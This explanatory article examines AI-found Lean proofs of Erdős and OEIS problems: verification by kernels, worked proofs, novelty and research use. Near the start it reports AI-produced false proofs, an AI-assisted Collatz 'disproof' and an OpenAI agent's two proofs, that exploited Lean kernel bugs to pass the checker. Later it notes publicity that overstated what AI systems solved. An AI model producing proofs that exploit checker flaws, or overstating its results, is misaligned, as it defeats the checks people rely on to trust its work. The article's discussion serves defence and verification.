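The next bug did affect Comparator. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number n with 3n + 1. The file contained no `sorry`, and the kernel accepted it. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour, according to their post-mortem, quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The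 kernel had failed to check one component of certain type definitions. An earlier stage of Lean catches this error in ordinary code, so triggering the bug required metaprogramming, code that constructs Lean declarations and sends them straight to the kernel.

The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) describes further fixes, released on 21 August. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported one of the bugs using the company's internal models, and an OpenAI agent then wrote two different false proofs that exploited it. The developers also made the kernel check some of the rules it generates, which it had previously accepted without checking.

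| Fixed in 2026 | Error in the official kernel | A check that was not affected |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Missing check on certain definitions | Comparator |
| 28 July | Missing check on part of some type definitions | An up-to-date nanoda |
| 21 August | A comparison could give a different result depending on earlier ones | nanoda |
| 21 August | The kernel could misjudge whether an expression was a proposition | Probably lean4lean, but not nanoda |
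| 21 August | A counter could overflow and corrupt memory | nanoda |

Nanoda and lean4lean are other implementations of the kernel. The release notices list no established theorem whose proof relied on one of these bugs.

The team checked the AlphaProof Nexus proofs with Lean 4.27, which predates all five fixes. Even so, it is very unlikely that any proof depends on a kernel bug. Exploiting the two July bugs required deliberate metaprogramming. A proof in number theory or combinatorics has little reason to contain any, and readers can look for it in the published files. Mathematicians can also check the ordinary-language versions of some main results without relying on Lean. Still, rechecking the proofs with a current kernel would be better evidence than reasoning about what they probably contain.

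### Checking with a second kernel

Lean's logic is small enough that other people can write their own kernels for it. Chris Bailey wrote one called nanoda in Rust, while the official kernel is written in C++, so the two are less likely to share programming errors. If Comparator runs both kernels, a false proof has to get past each one.

Both kernels can still accept the same false proof. The Collatz file also passed a week-old version of nanoda because of an unrelated bug that nanoda's developers had only just fixed. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) therefore advises people who need to guard against malicious proofs to update both kernels. One of the August bugs was also in nanoda, so even current versions of both kernels would have accepted the same false proof.

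Lean4lean offers less protection in principle because, as Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* page explains, it is derived directly from the official kernel and likely to share some of its bugs. It did share the bug behind the Collatz file, but Lean's developers believe it did not have the August bug that nanoda had. How closely two kernels are related is therefore only a rough guide to which bugs they share, and using several is safer than picking the one that looks most independent.

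The Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that tests Lean kernels against each other, had 36 entries in late November 2026, some of them variants of the same program. Its test suite includes 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. The official kernel, then at version 4.35.0, rejected all the invalid proofs and accepted all the valid ones. Many of the tests target specific kinds of mistake, so a bug found in one kernel can become a test for all the others.

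The valid proofs include all of Mathlib and a large proof about the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations of fluid flow. More than twenty other entries also accept the fluid-flow proof, so it is unlikely to depend on a quirk of the official kernel. When kernels disagree, someone has to find out which one is wrong. Lean4lean rejects the fluid-flow proof, and the site counts this as lean4lean's mistake.

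Rechecking a proof takes little computation compared with searching for one. The official kernel takes about 34 minutes of computing time to check all of Mathlib, nanoda takes 16, and the fastest checker takes about one.

### What outsiders can and cannot check

Anyone can compile the Lean proofs in Google DeepMind's GitHub repository and list their axioms. A more careful reader could compare the Formal Conjectures statement of an Erdős problem with the original question, then use Comparator, with nanoda enabled, to test the published proof against that statement. The trusted statement would then come from a repository open to outside scrutiny rather than from Google DeepMind's proof file, although Google DeepMind maintains that repository too. Neither check requires access to AlphaProof Nexus or trust in the language model that wrote the proof.

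Of the OEIS proofs, outsiders can recheck only the 38 that Adamczewski found in the repository. He later tested the same conjectures himself and has permanently archived the Lean proofs from that test. In a message to OEIS contributors, *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures*, he says an entry that cites one of these results should link to the Lean file as the authoritative version.

Readers can learn very little about the search from the proofs. A proof's validity in Lean doesn't depend on how many attempts the agent needed or whether a person suggested the key idea. For the success rates, the costs and the claim that the agent worked autonomously, readers have to rely on the team's own account. Since the full-featured agent is not public, outsiders can't repeat the run on the 353 Erdős statements to see whether it would solve the same nine. If they rebuilt agent A, its results would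 also depend on which version of Gemini they could still get.

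## Reading the proofs: four results worked through

A Lean proof settles whether a theorem is true, but few people could learn the mathematics from it. Steps that a mathematician would cover with "clearly" can take many lines, and the line with the key idea looks like all the others. Tsoukalas and colleagues therefore published ordinary-language versions of all nine Erdős proofs, two of the OEIS proofs and several results from the joint projects. The Erdős arguments are at most a page or two each, and a patient reader can follow several without specialist training.

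### From Lean back to ordinary mathematics

Six of the paper's authors wrote these versions: Gergely Bérczi, Moritz Firsching, Codrut Grosu, Anja Surina, George Tsoukalas and Adam Zsolt Wagner. A seventh, Henryk Michalewski, gave them drafts that an AI agent had generated. The team calls the results "deformalized" proofs.

The writers had to decide what to translate and what to leave out. The agent found several proofs for the second part of problem 12, and the team translated the first. A translation can also omit some steps that Lean requires. For example, Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 138*, the documentation of one of the Lean statements, defines a van der Waerden number through the set of all N that force a pattern to appear. The Lean proof then has to show that this set isn't empty, a classical theorem that the ordinary version can use without proof.

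Another option is to simplify the Lean proof before translating it. The AI prover Aristotle solved Erdős problem 728 in January 2026, and Boris Alexeev then ran Aristotle on its own proof to get a simpler one. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), a write-up in ordinary mathematics, follows the simpler proof.

Lean doesn't check the translations, so they can contain mistakes. In the supplement to the AlphaProof Nexus paper, for example, the link to the Lean proof of problem 741(ii) leads to the file for problem 12(ii). That mistake is harmless, but a reader who doubts a step in the text should check it in the Lean file.

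### Problem 138: where a red and a blue progression meet

W(k) is the smallest N for which every two-coloring of the numbers 1 to N contains k equally spaced numbers of one color. Equally spaced numbers form an arithmetic progression, and the distance between neighbors is its step. Coloring the first eight numbers red, red, blue, blue, red, red, blue, blue creates no one-colored progression of three terms. Every two-coloring of the first nine numbers contains such a progression, so W(3) = 9, which the textbook chapter *van der Waerden's Theorem* also gives.

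The agent settled Erdős's question, whether the gap between W(k) and W(k + 1) grows without limit, by showing that

W(k + 1) ≥ W(k) + k.

The proof starts from a coloring of the numbers 1 to W(k) − 1 that contains no one-colored progression of k terms. Such a coloring exists by the definition of W(k). The aim is to add k more numbers, one at a time, without completing a one-colored progression of k + 1 terms. The proof does this greedily, coloring each new number red if that is safe and blue otherwise. If at least one color is safe at every step, the result is a coloring of W(k) + k − 1 numbers with no one-colored progression of k + 1 terms, so W(k + 1) must be larger than W(k) + k − 1.

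For k = 3, the rule extends the coloring of the first eight numbers by making 9, 10 and 11 red. The resulting coloring contains no one-colored progression of four terms, so W(4) is at least 12.

The rule could get stuck at a number n only if both colors were unsafe. In that case, n would be the next term of both a red progression of k terms with some step r and a blue progression of k terms with some step b.

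The original coloring had no one-colored progression of k terms, so each progression must include at least one added number. Its last term, just before n, is therefore an added number. Only k numbers are added, and n is one of them, so the steps r and b are at most k − 1.

The number n − rb is b steps back from n along the red progression, so it is red. It is also r steps back along the blue progression, so it is blue. No number can be both, so the rule never gets stuck. The limit on r and b matters because each progression has only k terms, and going back b or r steps must not run past the end.

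With k = 4, r = 2 and b = 3, for example, the two progressions collide at n − 6.

| Steps back from n | Red progression | Blue progression |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | n − 2 | n − 3 |
| 2 | n − 4 | **n − 6** |
| 3 | **n − 6** | n − 9 |
| 4 | n − 8 | n − 12 |

We can add one more number and improve the bound to W(k) + k + 1, because steps of length k would also stay within the k terms. Thomas Bloom pointed out a different extension, in which the forbidden red and blue progressions have different lengths, and asked what one can prove with the method for more than two colors.

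As an estimate of the numbers themselves, the bound is very weak.

| k | W(k) | Lower bound from the previous value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | |
| 3 | 9 | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| 4 | 35 | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| 5 | 178 | 35 + 4 = 39 |

Much stronger estimates have existed for decades. Elwyn Berlekamp proved in 1968 that W(k) is greater than (k − 1) × 2ᵏ⁻¹ whenever k − 1 is prime, a result quoted in *A resolution of Erdős Problem #190 via Erdős-Lovász, BCT, and Baker-Harman-Pintz* (2026). For k = 4, that gives more than 24. Research on the size of these numbers continues, including in *A new lower bound for two-color van der Waerden numbers* (2026). But a bound on size doesn't answer Erdős's question, because a sequence can grow very fast overall and still occasionally have two neighboring values close together, a possibility the greedy argument rules out.

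### Problem 125: a density that keeps falling

In problem 125, the members of A have only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3, and the members of B have only those digits in base 4. The agent proved that the sumset A + B has lower density zero. Hasler and Melfi had earlier lowered the upper bound on the lower density to about 0.70.

The proof relies on powers of 3 that are close to powers of 4, such as 3⁵ = 243 and 4⁴ = 256. Below 243, the largest member of A is 121, which is 11111 in base 3. Below 256, the largest member of B is 85, which is 1111 in base 4. A sum smaller than 243 is therefore at most 121 + 85 = 206, so the numbers from 207 to 242 are missing from A + B.

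A single gap does not affect the long-run density. The agent's proof shows that the same shortage recurs at ever larger scales, each time multiplying the density by a factor below 1.

Choose a starting scale N₀ and consider the sums a + b that are smaller than 243 × N₀. Split a after its last five base-3 digits, and b after its last four base-4 digits:

a = 243a′ + a″, with a″ at most 121

b = 256b′ + b″, with b″ at most 85

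The leading parts a′ and b′ still have only the digits 0 and 1, so they belong to A and B. Adding the two lines and writing 256 as 243 + 13 gives

a + b = 243(a′ + b′) + (13b′ + a″ + b″).

The first bracket is a member of A + B and is smaller than N₀. The second bracket is a whole number between 0 and 13N₀ + 206, because b′ is also smaller than N₀, so it can take at most 13N₀ + 207 values.

The two brackets together determine the sum. The number of sums below 243 × N₀ is therefore at most the number of members of A + B below N₀, times 13N₀ + 207. Dividing by 243 × N₀ turns these counts into shares:

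share up to 243 × N₀ ≤ share up to N₀ × (13N₀ + 207)/243.

| N₀ | Factor | Decimal | Does the density bound fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 220/243 | 0.905 | Yes |
| 2 | 233/243 | 0.959 | Yes |
| 3 | 246/243 | 1.012 | No |

The method fails at N₀ = 3 because the difference of 13 between the two powers is multiplied by the starting scale. A larger scale needs two powers with a smaller relative difference. For instance, 3⁵³ and 4⁴² differ by about 0.2%, which keeps the factor below 1 for every N₀ up to 79.

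Suitable powers always exist because log 4 / log 3 is irrational. Dirichlet's approximation theorem then guarantees arbitrarily large powers of 3 and 4 whose ratio is as close to 1 as we like. As the difference becomes negligible, only the trailing digits matter. The trailing digits of a cover about half of the range and those of b about a third, so the factor approaches 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6. The agent's proof needs only a factor of 0.99.

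Starting at any scale, the proof finds two powers close enough to reduce the density by at least 1%, then repeats the step from the new, larger scale. After r rounds the density is at most 0.99ʳ, which tends to 0 as r grows.

The scales grow quickly. Starting from a scale of 1, the pair 243 and 256 leads to a scale of 243. The next pair close enough for that scale is 3⁶⁶⁵ and 4⁵²⁷, which have 318 digits each, so nobody could check the second round by counting.

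### Problem 846: turning triangles into straight lines

Problem 846 concerns infinite sets of points in the plane. Suppose that from any finite subset of such a set, we can choose at least a fixed fraction of the points so that no three lie on a line. Erdős and his co-authors asked whether the whole set must then split into finitely many parts, each with no three points on a line. The agent constructed a counterexample.

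It turned the question into one about graphs, which are networks of vertices joined by edges. Take infinitely many vertices, join every pair, and label the vertices with numbers. The edge between the vertices labelled a and b becomes the point

(a + b, a² + ab + b²).

This formula always maps the three edges of a triangle to three points on a line. The vertices 1, 2 and 3 give a simple test case.

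| Edge | Point |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | (3, 7) |
| 1 and 3 | (4, 13) |
| 2 and 3 | (5, 19) |

Each point is one unit to the right of the previous one and six units higher, so all three lie on a line with slope 6. In general, the line for a triangle with vertices a, b and c has slope a + b + c, and here 1 + 2 + 3 = 6.

The proof also needs the converse, that three points lie on a line only if their edges form a triangle. This is false if the labels are 1, 2, 3 and so on. The edges joining 1 to 6, 2 to 5 and 3 to 4 don't form a triangle, but each pair of labels adds up to 7, so the three points lie on the same vertical line.

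To prevent such coincidences, the agent chose labels that grow extremely fast. The nth label is 100 to the power 4ⁿ, so the first three are 1 followed by 8, 32 and 128 zeros. Three points lie on a line exactly when a certain expression in their coordinates equals zero. With labels this far apart, the term with the highest power of the largest label outweighs all the others combined, so the expression can't be zero unless the edges form a triangle.

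The proof finishes with a standard fact about graphs, that any n edges include at least n/2 that contain no triangle. We can find these edges by dividing the vertices into two groups and moving a vertex to the other group whenever more than half of its edges stay inside its own group. Each move increases the number of edges between the groups, so the process stops, and at least half of the edges then run between the groups. These edges can't form a triangle, because two of a triangle's three vertices must be in the same group. Any n points in the set therefore include at least n/2 with no three on a line, as the problem requires.

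The second fact is Ramsey's theorem. If we color every edge of the infinite graph with one of finitely many colors, some triangle has all its edges in the same color. Splitting the points into finitely many parts amounts to coloring the edges, so one part always contains three points on a line. For two parts, six vertices are enough, so however we split the 15 points from the first six labels, one part contains three points on a line.

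Putterman, Sawhney and Valiant (2026) had the same idea at about the same time. In *On infinite sets with no 3 on a line*, they gave another construction with the same fraction of one half and added that the result could also be deduced from earlier work.

### Problem 12(i): blocks that cannot interfere with each other

The first part of problem 12 asks for an infinite set of positive whole numbers that has many members even though no member divides the sum of two larger ones. For example, 5, 7 and 8 can't all belong to the set, because 5 divides 7 + 8. The agent proved that some such set has more than c√N members up to N, for a fixed c > 0 and every large enough N. The paper's summary table gives only the weaker result that this holds for infinitely many N.

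The agent's set is made up of blocks. Each block lies between its starting point P and 1.1P, and the next block begins much further along.

To rule out conflicts between blocks, the proof assigns each block its own odd prime. Every member of a block is divisible by that block's prime and leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by the prime of any earlier block. The Chinese Remainder Theorem guarantees that such numbers exist, since it lets us choose the remainders for different primes independently.

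| Block's prime | Required remainders | Numbers that qualify |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 for 3 | Multiples of 3 |
| 5 | 1 for 3; 0 for 5 | 10, 25, 40, ... |
| 7 | 1 for 3 and 5; 0 for 7 | 91, 196, 301, ... |

Suppose that a belongs to the block with prime 5 and divides b + c, where b comes from a later block. Then 5 also divides b + c. But b leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5, while c leaves 0 if it is in the same block as a and 1 if it is in a later one. The sum leaves a remainder of 1 or 2, so 5 doesn't divide it. The same argument works for every odd prime. It would fail for the prime 2, because two remainders of 1 add to 2, which is divisible by 2.

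Within a block, a, b and c all lie between P and 1.1P. The sum b + c is then between 2P and 2.2P, so the only multiple of a it could equal is 2a, which would put a halfway between b and c. The agent avoided this by basing the members of each block on the set A from problem 125, which contains no three equally spaced numbers, since twice a member of A has only the digits 0 and 2 in base 3, and two members can add up to such a number only if they agree in every digit.

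However, the proof doesn't need this last precaution. The rule applies only when b and c are both larger than a, so b + c is greater than 2a. Within a block, it is also less than 3a. No multiple of a lies strictly between 2a and 3a, so no conflict can arise inside a block, however its members are spaced. A block could contain every number in its range that has the right remainders.

That would make the blocks much denser. If the kth block starts near 2^(k⁴), for example, the simpler construction also answers the second part of problem 12. The agent's own proof of that part uses a more sophisticated set without equally spaced numbers. Lean accepts the longer argument because an unnecessary ingredient doesn't make a proof wrong. A reader of the ordinary-language version can notice the unnecessary ingredient within a few minutes.

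The set must also have enough members. The agent gave each block about as many members as the square root of the next block's starting point, so just before the next block begins, the count is about √N or more. Inside a block, N is less than twice the block's starting point, so the previous block's members alone bring the count to at least about √N/√2, or 0.7 × √N.

The agent's choice of members lets a narrow block contain this many. Of the 3ᵏ numbers with up to k digits in base 3, exactly 2ᵏ have only the digits 0 and 1. This is roughly the total raised to the power 0.63, well above the square root of the total. The drawback is that the members are very large, and even the smallest in the agent's set has more than 3,800 digits.

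### The other results

The remaining five Erdős results and the two published OEIS proofs use similar methods. Problem 152 concerns Sidon sets, whose pairwise sums are all different. A sum is called isolated if neither neighboring whole number is also a sum.

| Result | Question | Answer | Idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12(ii) | Can a set obeying the rule in 12(i) have at least N¹⁻ᵋ members up to N, for every ε > 0 and all large enough N? | Yes | Similar blocks, filled with a denser set that has no three equally spaced members |
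| 26, variant | If the reciprocals of A's members add up to infinity, can we always add some k to every member so that the multiples of the new numbers fill as large a share of the number line as we like? | No. For one such A, the share is below 3/4 for every k | Choose remainders so that, for any k, all members from some point on become multiples of the same prime |
| 152 | Does the number of isolated sums grow without limit as a Sidon set gets larger? | Yes. With n members there are at least (n² − 100n − 16)/16 | Compare how often sums, and differences, lie 1, 2 or 3 apart |
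| 741(i) | If A + A has positive upper density, can we split A into two parts whose sumsets both have it? | Yes | Give alternate stretches of the number line to each part, with every stretch far longer than all earlier ones together |
| 741(ii) | Can every number be a sum of two members of A, although no split of A gives two parts whose sumsets both have bounded gaps? | Yes | Leave long stretches with a single member, which some sums cannot do without |
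| A051293 | Is the proposed approximation for the number of subsets of {1, ..., n} with an integer average correct? | Yes | Use complex roots of unity to pick out the right subsets, then show that all but the main term is negligible |
| A228143 | Does the eighth root of a certain power series have only whole-number coefficients? | Yes | Show that 16 divides every coefficient after the first, then find the root term by term |

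The construction for 741(ii) also works with small numbers. The first nearly empty stretch runs from 550 to 1101, and the only member of A in it is 1000. Two members below 550 add up to at most 1098, so the sums 1100 and 1101 both require 1000. If A is split in two, the part without 1000 can't produce either sum. Later stretches cause increasingly long gaps in the same way. At least one of the two parts has infinitely many of these gaps in its sums, so there is no upper limit on their length.

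The bound for problem 152 gives no information about sets with 100 members or fewer, since n² − 100n − 16 is then negative. That doesn't matter for Erdős's question, which concerns what happens as the sets grow.

The main term of the formula for A051293 has a simple explanation. A subset with k members has an integer average if k divides their sum, which happens for about one in k such subsets. Most subsets of {1, ..., n} have around n/2 members, so about 2/n of all 2ⁿ subsets should qualify, or 2ⁿ⁺¹/n in total. The numbers in the correction terms, 1, 3, 13, 75 and 541, also count the possible rankings of one to five competitors when ties are allowed. The next number in that pattern, 4,683, appears in the agent's proof as the leading coefficient of the remaining error.

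The first few terms of the eighth root in A228143 can be checked by hand. The original series begins 1 + 48x + 161,856x². Replacing x with x/3, as the conjecture requires, gives 1 + 16x + 17,984x². The eighth root of this series begins 1 + 2x + 2,234x². The agent proved that every coefficient in the root is a whole number.

### What the proofs have in common

Most of the Erdős proofs are explicit constructions. Six construct a set or a way of splitting one, and the proof for problem 138 constructs a coloring. The exceptions are problems 125 and 152, for which the agent proved a general limit by counting.

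The proofs use old tools. The Chinese Remainder Theorem appears in three of the nine, and Dirichlet's and Ramsey's theorems are standard university material. With one exception, the most recent named ingredient is Felix Behrend's 1946 method for building dense sets without equally spaced members, used in problem 12(ii). The exception is Imre Ruzsa's counterexample to the original form of problem 26, which the agent's solution to the variant resembles. The agent combined these tools to fit the problem, for example by applying Ramsey's theorem to points in the plane through a formula that turns triangles into lines.

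The proofs also use numbers that grow so fast that each new one, or each new block, outweighs everything before it. In the split for 741(i), the members of earlier stretches become too few to affect the density. The constants are generous too. The proof for problem 125 uses a factor of 0.99 when it could get close to 5/6, and the labels in problem 846 are far larger than small graphs require. A human author might choose neater values, but generous ones probably suit a search in Lean, where the agent has to prove every inequality in full and a wide margin makes that easier.

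## Judging what a machine-found proof adds

Lean can verify that a theorem follows from its axioms, and a careful reader can confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. To judge what the result is worth, mathematicians also ask whether it solves the whole problem or only part of it, whether anyone had already proved it or seriously tried to, and whether other people can use the ideas in the proof. The answers differ a lot among the nine Erdős results.

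### How much of each problem the agent solved

In their abstract, Tsoukalas and colleagues write that the agent resolved 9 of 353 "open Erdős problems". The nine are Lean statements from seven numbered problems. In a footnote to their benchmark paper, Adamczewski and Bloom counted four of the seven problems as unambiguously resolved.

| Problem | What the agent settled | What remained open | Status of the problem |
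|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Parts (i) and (ii) | Part (iii): can the reciprocals of such a set's members add up to infinity? | Open |
| 26 | A variant that Erdős did not pose | Nothing | Resolved |
| 125 | The lower density is zero | Whether the upper density is positive | Resolved |
| 138 | A variant about gaps, which Erdős did pose | The main conjecture | Open |
| 152 | The whole question | Nothing | Resolved |
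| 741 | Part (i) for two meanings of "density", and part (ii) | Part (i) for lower density | Marked solved, but required interpretation |
| 846 | The whole question | Nothing | Resolved |

The total is therefore four problems, or five with problem 741. A success rate per problem would also need a new denominator, the number of numbered problems the 353 statements come from, which the paper doesn't give.

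Problem 26 counts as resolved because the agent proved more than Erdős's question required. Erdős asked whether, for any set whose reciprocals add up to infinity, we can add some number k to every member so that the multiples of the new numbers include almost every whole number. Imre Ruzsa's counterexample settled that question but left open a variant posed by the number theorist Gérald Tenenbaum, which is whether some k always gets us to 99%, 99.9%, or any other share short of everything. The agent constructed a set for which the share stays below 75% whatever k is, and the estimates in its proof give a tighter bound of about a third.

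In problem 138, the agent answered a side question. Adamczewski and Bloom chose the main conjecture for their benchmark because they thought it best captured the spirit of the problem.

Mathematicians regularly publish partial results, and a small step towards a famous conjecture can matter more than a full solution to a problem few people know. But "nine problems solved" is misleading about how much of Bloom's list the agent solved.

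### When an "open" problem already has a solution

In October 2025, OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten Erdős problems that Bloom's website listed as open. The model had found the solutions in published papers, although the announcement sounded like it meant ten new proofs. Some mathematicians already suspected that the list was out of date. According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, Mehtaab Sawhney of Columbia University came across problem 339 while browsing the site that month and doubted that it was still open. The episode brought the site much more attention, and Terence Tao later set up a public wiki to track what AI had contributed to each problem.

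A problem labeled "open" may already have been solved. In practice, the label means roughly that at least one mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and didn't find one. Such solutions can be very hard to find because the answer to a minor question is rarely worth a paper of its own, later papers seldom cite it, and the paper that contains it may not mention Erdős.

It happened again two months later, on Christmas morning, when Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a solution to problem 333 that he and his friend Liam Price had obtained from an LLM. He believed it was the first unsolved Erdős problem an LLM had solved fully autonomously. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). Barreto, who had now made this mistake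 twice, asked everyone on the site to put more effort into searching the literature.

A larger study, reported in January 2026 by a team led by Google DeepMind, gives an idea of how common this is. The team ran Gemini systematically on about 700 conjectures marked as open. Gemini solved four and found old, forgotten solutions to nine others. Counting all thirteen as new would have more than tripled the number of new solutions.

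### How new the nine results were

Two of the agent's seven problems turned out to be close to existing work. One is problem 846, about points on a line. The construction that Putterman and colleagues published came from an internal OpenAI model, so two AI systems had found the same idea independently. Someone in the discussion on Bloom's site then pointed out that the result also follows from a projection argument in *Colouring versus density in integers and Hales–Jewett cubes*, a 2024 paper by Christian Reiher, Vojtěch Rödl and Marcelo Sales. A person searching for sets of points with no three on a line could easily miss this paper.

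The other is problem 12. Its parts (i) and (ii) are the two questions that Tsoukalas and colleagues describe as having been open for 56 years, which featured prominently in the news coverage. A minor change to Erdős and Sárközy's original construction would have answered both, so the method had been available the whole time. However, Tomasz Schoen in 2001, Stephan Baier in 2004, and Christian Elsholtz and Stefan Planitzer in 2016 all worked on the problem and obtained only partial results. The agent's answer is less original because the change was minor, but it still settled something that several specialists had not.

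Adamczewski and Bloom similarly say that a small change to a known method may solve even a famously difficult open problem. Problem 12 is typical. Many of the first Erdős problems that AI solved without human help had short solutions using standard techniques, and people often found afterwards that an earlier paper contained a very similar result with much the same proof.

Johannes Schmitt reaches a mixed verdict in the comments he and colleagues gave to the Science Media Center Germany. He notes that he is not an expert in the fields concerned and describes his impression of how other mathematicians reacted. He says some results were real progress on small questions that people had tried and failed to answer, while others were incomplete or had parallels in the literature that nobody had recognized as a way to prove them. Among the seven problems, problem 125 had resisted earlier attempts,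 problem 138 is still open, and problems 12 and 846 were closer to existing work than anyone had noticed.

### Whether the problems mattered

Problem 125 is the clearest example of a question that specialists had worked on recently. Erdős conjectured in 1996 that the sums in question have positive density. Hasler and Melfi (2024), in *On sums of distinct powers of 3 and 4*, proved that there are at least about x^0.97777 of them up to x. If we ignore a constant factor, that guarantees about 74% of the numbers up to a million but only 0.6% of the numbers up to 10¹⁰⁰, so the bound did not settle whether the conjecture was true. Two years later, the agent's proof showed that it is false for lower density.

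Most Erdős problems that AI has solved did not have this kind of history. Bloom's complaint that many were obscure is about AI results in general, not these seven in particular. He makes an exception for problems 90 (the unit distance conjecture), 146 and 183, which were famous in their fields and the subject of numerous papers. Adamczewski and Bloom call the solutions to these three a watershed in AI's ability to do meaningful mathematical research. None of the three is among AlphaProof Nexus's nine results.

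The OEIS conjectures are probably less important on average, and Adamczewski and Bloom describe their mathematical significance as uncertain.

Still, settling neglected questions cheaply has some value. When Bloom started his list in 2023, he hoped that modern methods would clear up many of the obscure problems and leave a core of interesting, difficult ones. According to Quanta Magazine, 111 problems changed from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, though for some of them this only meant finding or verifying an earlier solution. An agent that can settle a forgotten question for a few hundred dollars speeds up this work. It can also save effort, since nobody now needs to try to prove that the sums in problem 125 have positive lower density.

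The benefit is smaller if experts then have to spend a lot of time on each answer. Specialists could do this for nine short proofs. But according to Laura Schmitt's *Can AI do maths without mathematicians?* (2026), OpenAI's October release contains over 700 manuscripts on some 370 families of problems. Giving each one the same attention would be a very large job.

### What others can do with a proof

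A proof is more useful if its argument also proves something else. The proof for problem 125 does well by this standard. It works because the trailing digits cover about 1/2 of the range in base 3 and 1/3 in base 4, and these shares add up to less than 1. In base n, numbers with only the digits 0 and 1 cover about 1/(n − 1) of the range, so we can try the same argument with other bases.

| Bases | Sum of the shares | Does the argument give lower density zero? |
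|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6 | Yes |
| 3 and 5 | 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4 | Yes |
| 4, 5 and 7 | 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/6 = 3/4 | Yes |
| 3, 4 and 5 | 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 = 13/12 | No |

With three bases, we need powers of all three that are close together, and a version of Dirichlet's theorem for several numbers at once guarantees them. Melfi had suggested that sums of this kind have positive density whenever the bases share no common factors and the sums are numerous enough in principle. The first three rows are counterexamples to this if "density" means lower density. The last row shows where the method stops, which is useful to anyone who wants to continue.

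The solution to the unit distance problem had much greater influence. Mathematicians applied related techniques to other important problems within days and improved the result within weeks. Bloom and three others used such techniques to disprove a version of another long-standing conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers. The Fields medalist Tim Gowers wrote that, if a human had submitted the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, "I would have recommended acceptance without any hesitation." The nine AlphaProof Nexus proofs have led to nothing comparable so far, although Bloom suggested an extension of the argument for problem 138.

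### The dispute over proofs that nobody understands

Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people without much mathematical training are increasingly posting papers of 100 to 200 pages in which AI found the proof, checked it and wrote it up. No human has read such a paper, he says, and "no human is going to read it". Putting the proofs in Lean would make the theorems trustworthy but no easier to understand.

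Some mathematicians think that such proofs could do harm. Johannes Schmitt reports protests against companies that use open questions to test their latest models and then exploit the answers for publicity. The protesters also worry that a badly written solution with little insight could hold back the field, which could happen if it put people off looking for a better one. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, has stopped working on them because AI now solves them and "there is no point anymore". Zhang reports a related fear that heavy use of AI will weaken mathematicians' motivation to explore problems and understand proofs.

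Schmitt disagrees with the protesters. He thinks mathematical questions belong to everyone and that mathematicians should not reserve them for themselves. He also expects future models to write up results clearly, have good ideas and open new lines of research, although he considers today's models weak at all three. His first argument is stronger. After a machine has found an ugly proof, a mathematician can still look for a more illuminating one, and knowing the answer usually helps. But the worry about motivation remains, because someone has to want the better proof enough to spend months on it for less credit. The Vienna mathematicians Nathanaël Berestycki and Vera Fischer, whom Laura Schmitt interviewed, accept that the field will never be the same and argue that mathematics is far more than producing proofs quickly.

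Wouter van Doorn, who does mathematics in his spare time, shows how people can add understanding after a machine finds a proof. He credits AI with most of the ideas in his recent papers. He takes an LLM's argument apart until he understands it, then simplifies and generalizes it, and he says the resulting proofs are easier to read than the original. The AlphaProof Nexus team did part of this work for the nine Erdős results, but for only two of the 44 OEIS proofs.

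Journals and conferences can also require authors to understand their work. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires every 2027 submission to include a video in which an author explains the work. Its program committee explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The First Proof initiative places some of the responsibility on the AI systems, because its referees grade novelty, exposition and the accuracy of citations as well as correctness. They can ask for revisions, as a journal would, but each submission takes two or three experts, and the grading must be repeated for every new system.

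## Using the search inside research projects

In the two large runs, the agent worked through fixed lists of problems without help. Tsoukalas and colleagues also used it in five research areas, where people chose a question, stated it in Lean and decided what to try next. Their contribution varied a lot. In algebraic geometry, they supplied a set of problems. For a question from Ben Green's list, they had to correct the question and give the agent a specific counterexample to check.

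### Optimization: finding a step schedule and its proof

In a min-max problem, one player chooses x to make a quantity L(x, y) small, and an opponent chooses y to make it large. The goal is to find a saddle point, a pair of choices where neither player can do better by changing only their own. Such problems arise in game theory and machine learning. The project dealt with the convex-concave case, where L is bowl-shaped in x and dome-shaped in y.

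The obvious method is gradient descent-ascent, which moves x a little downhill and y a little uphill at each step. It can fail even for L = xy, whose saddle point is x = y = 0. With a step size of 0.1, every step multiplies the squared distance from the saddle point by 1.01, so the method spirals outwards.

Anchored gradient descent-ascent adds a pull back towards the starting point. If z stands for x and y together, the rule is

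zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − αₜG(zₜ) + βₜ(z₀ − zₜ).

G(z) contains the slopes of L, with the sign reversed for y so that x moves downhill and y uphill. It is zero at a saddle point, so the size of G(zₜ) measures the remaining error. The schedule consists of the values of the step size αₜ and the strength of the pull βₜ, which both shrink over time.

In 2019 Ernest Ryu, Kun Yuan and Wotao Yin proved a convergence rate that gets close to 1/t but never reaches it. *An Improved Last-Iterate Convergence Rate for Anchored Gradient Descent Ascent* (Surina, Suggala and colleagues, 2026) presents the agent's proof that a suitable schedule achieves 1/t exactly.

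| | 2019 schedule | Agent's schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Step size αₜ | (1 − p)/(t + 1)ᵖ | 1/(K√(t + γ)) |
| Pull βₜ | (1 − p)γ/(t + 1) | γ/(t + γ) |
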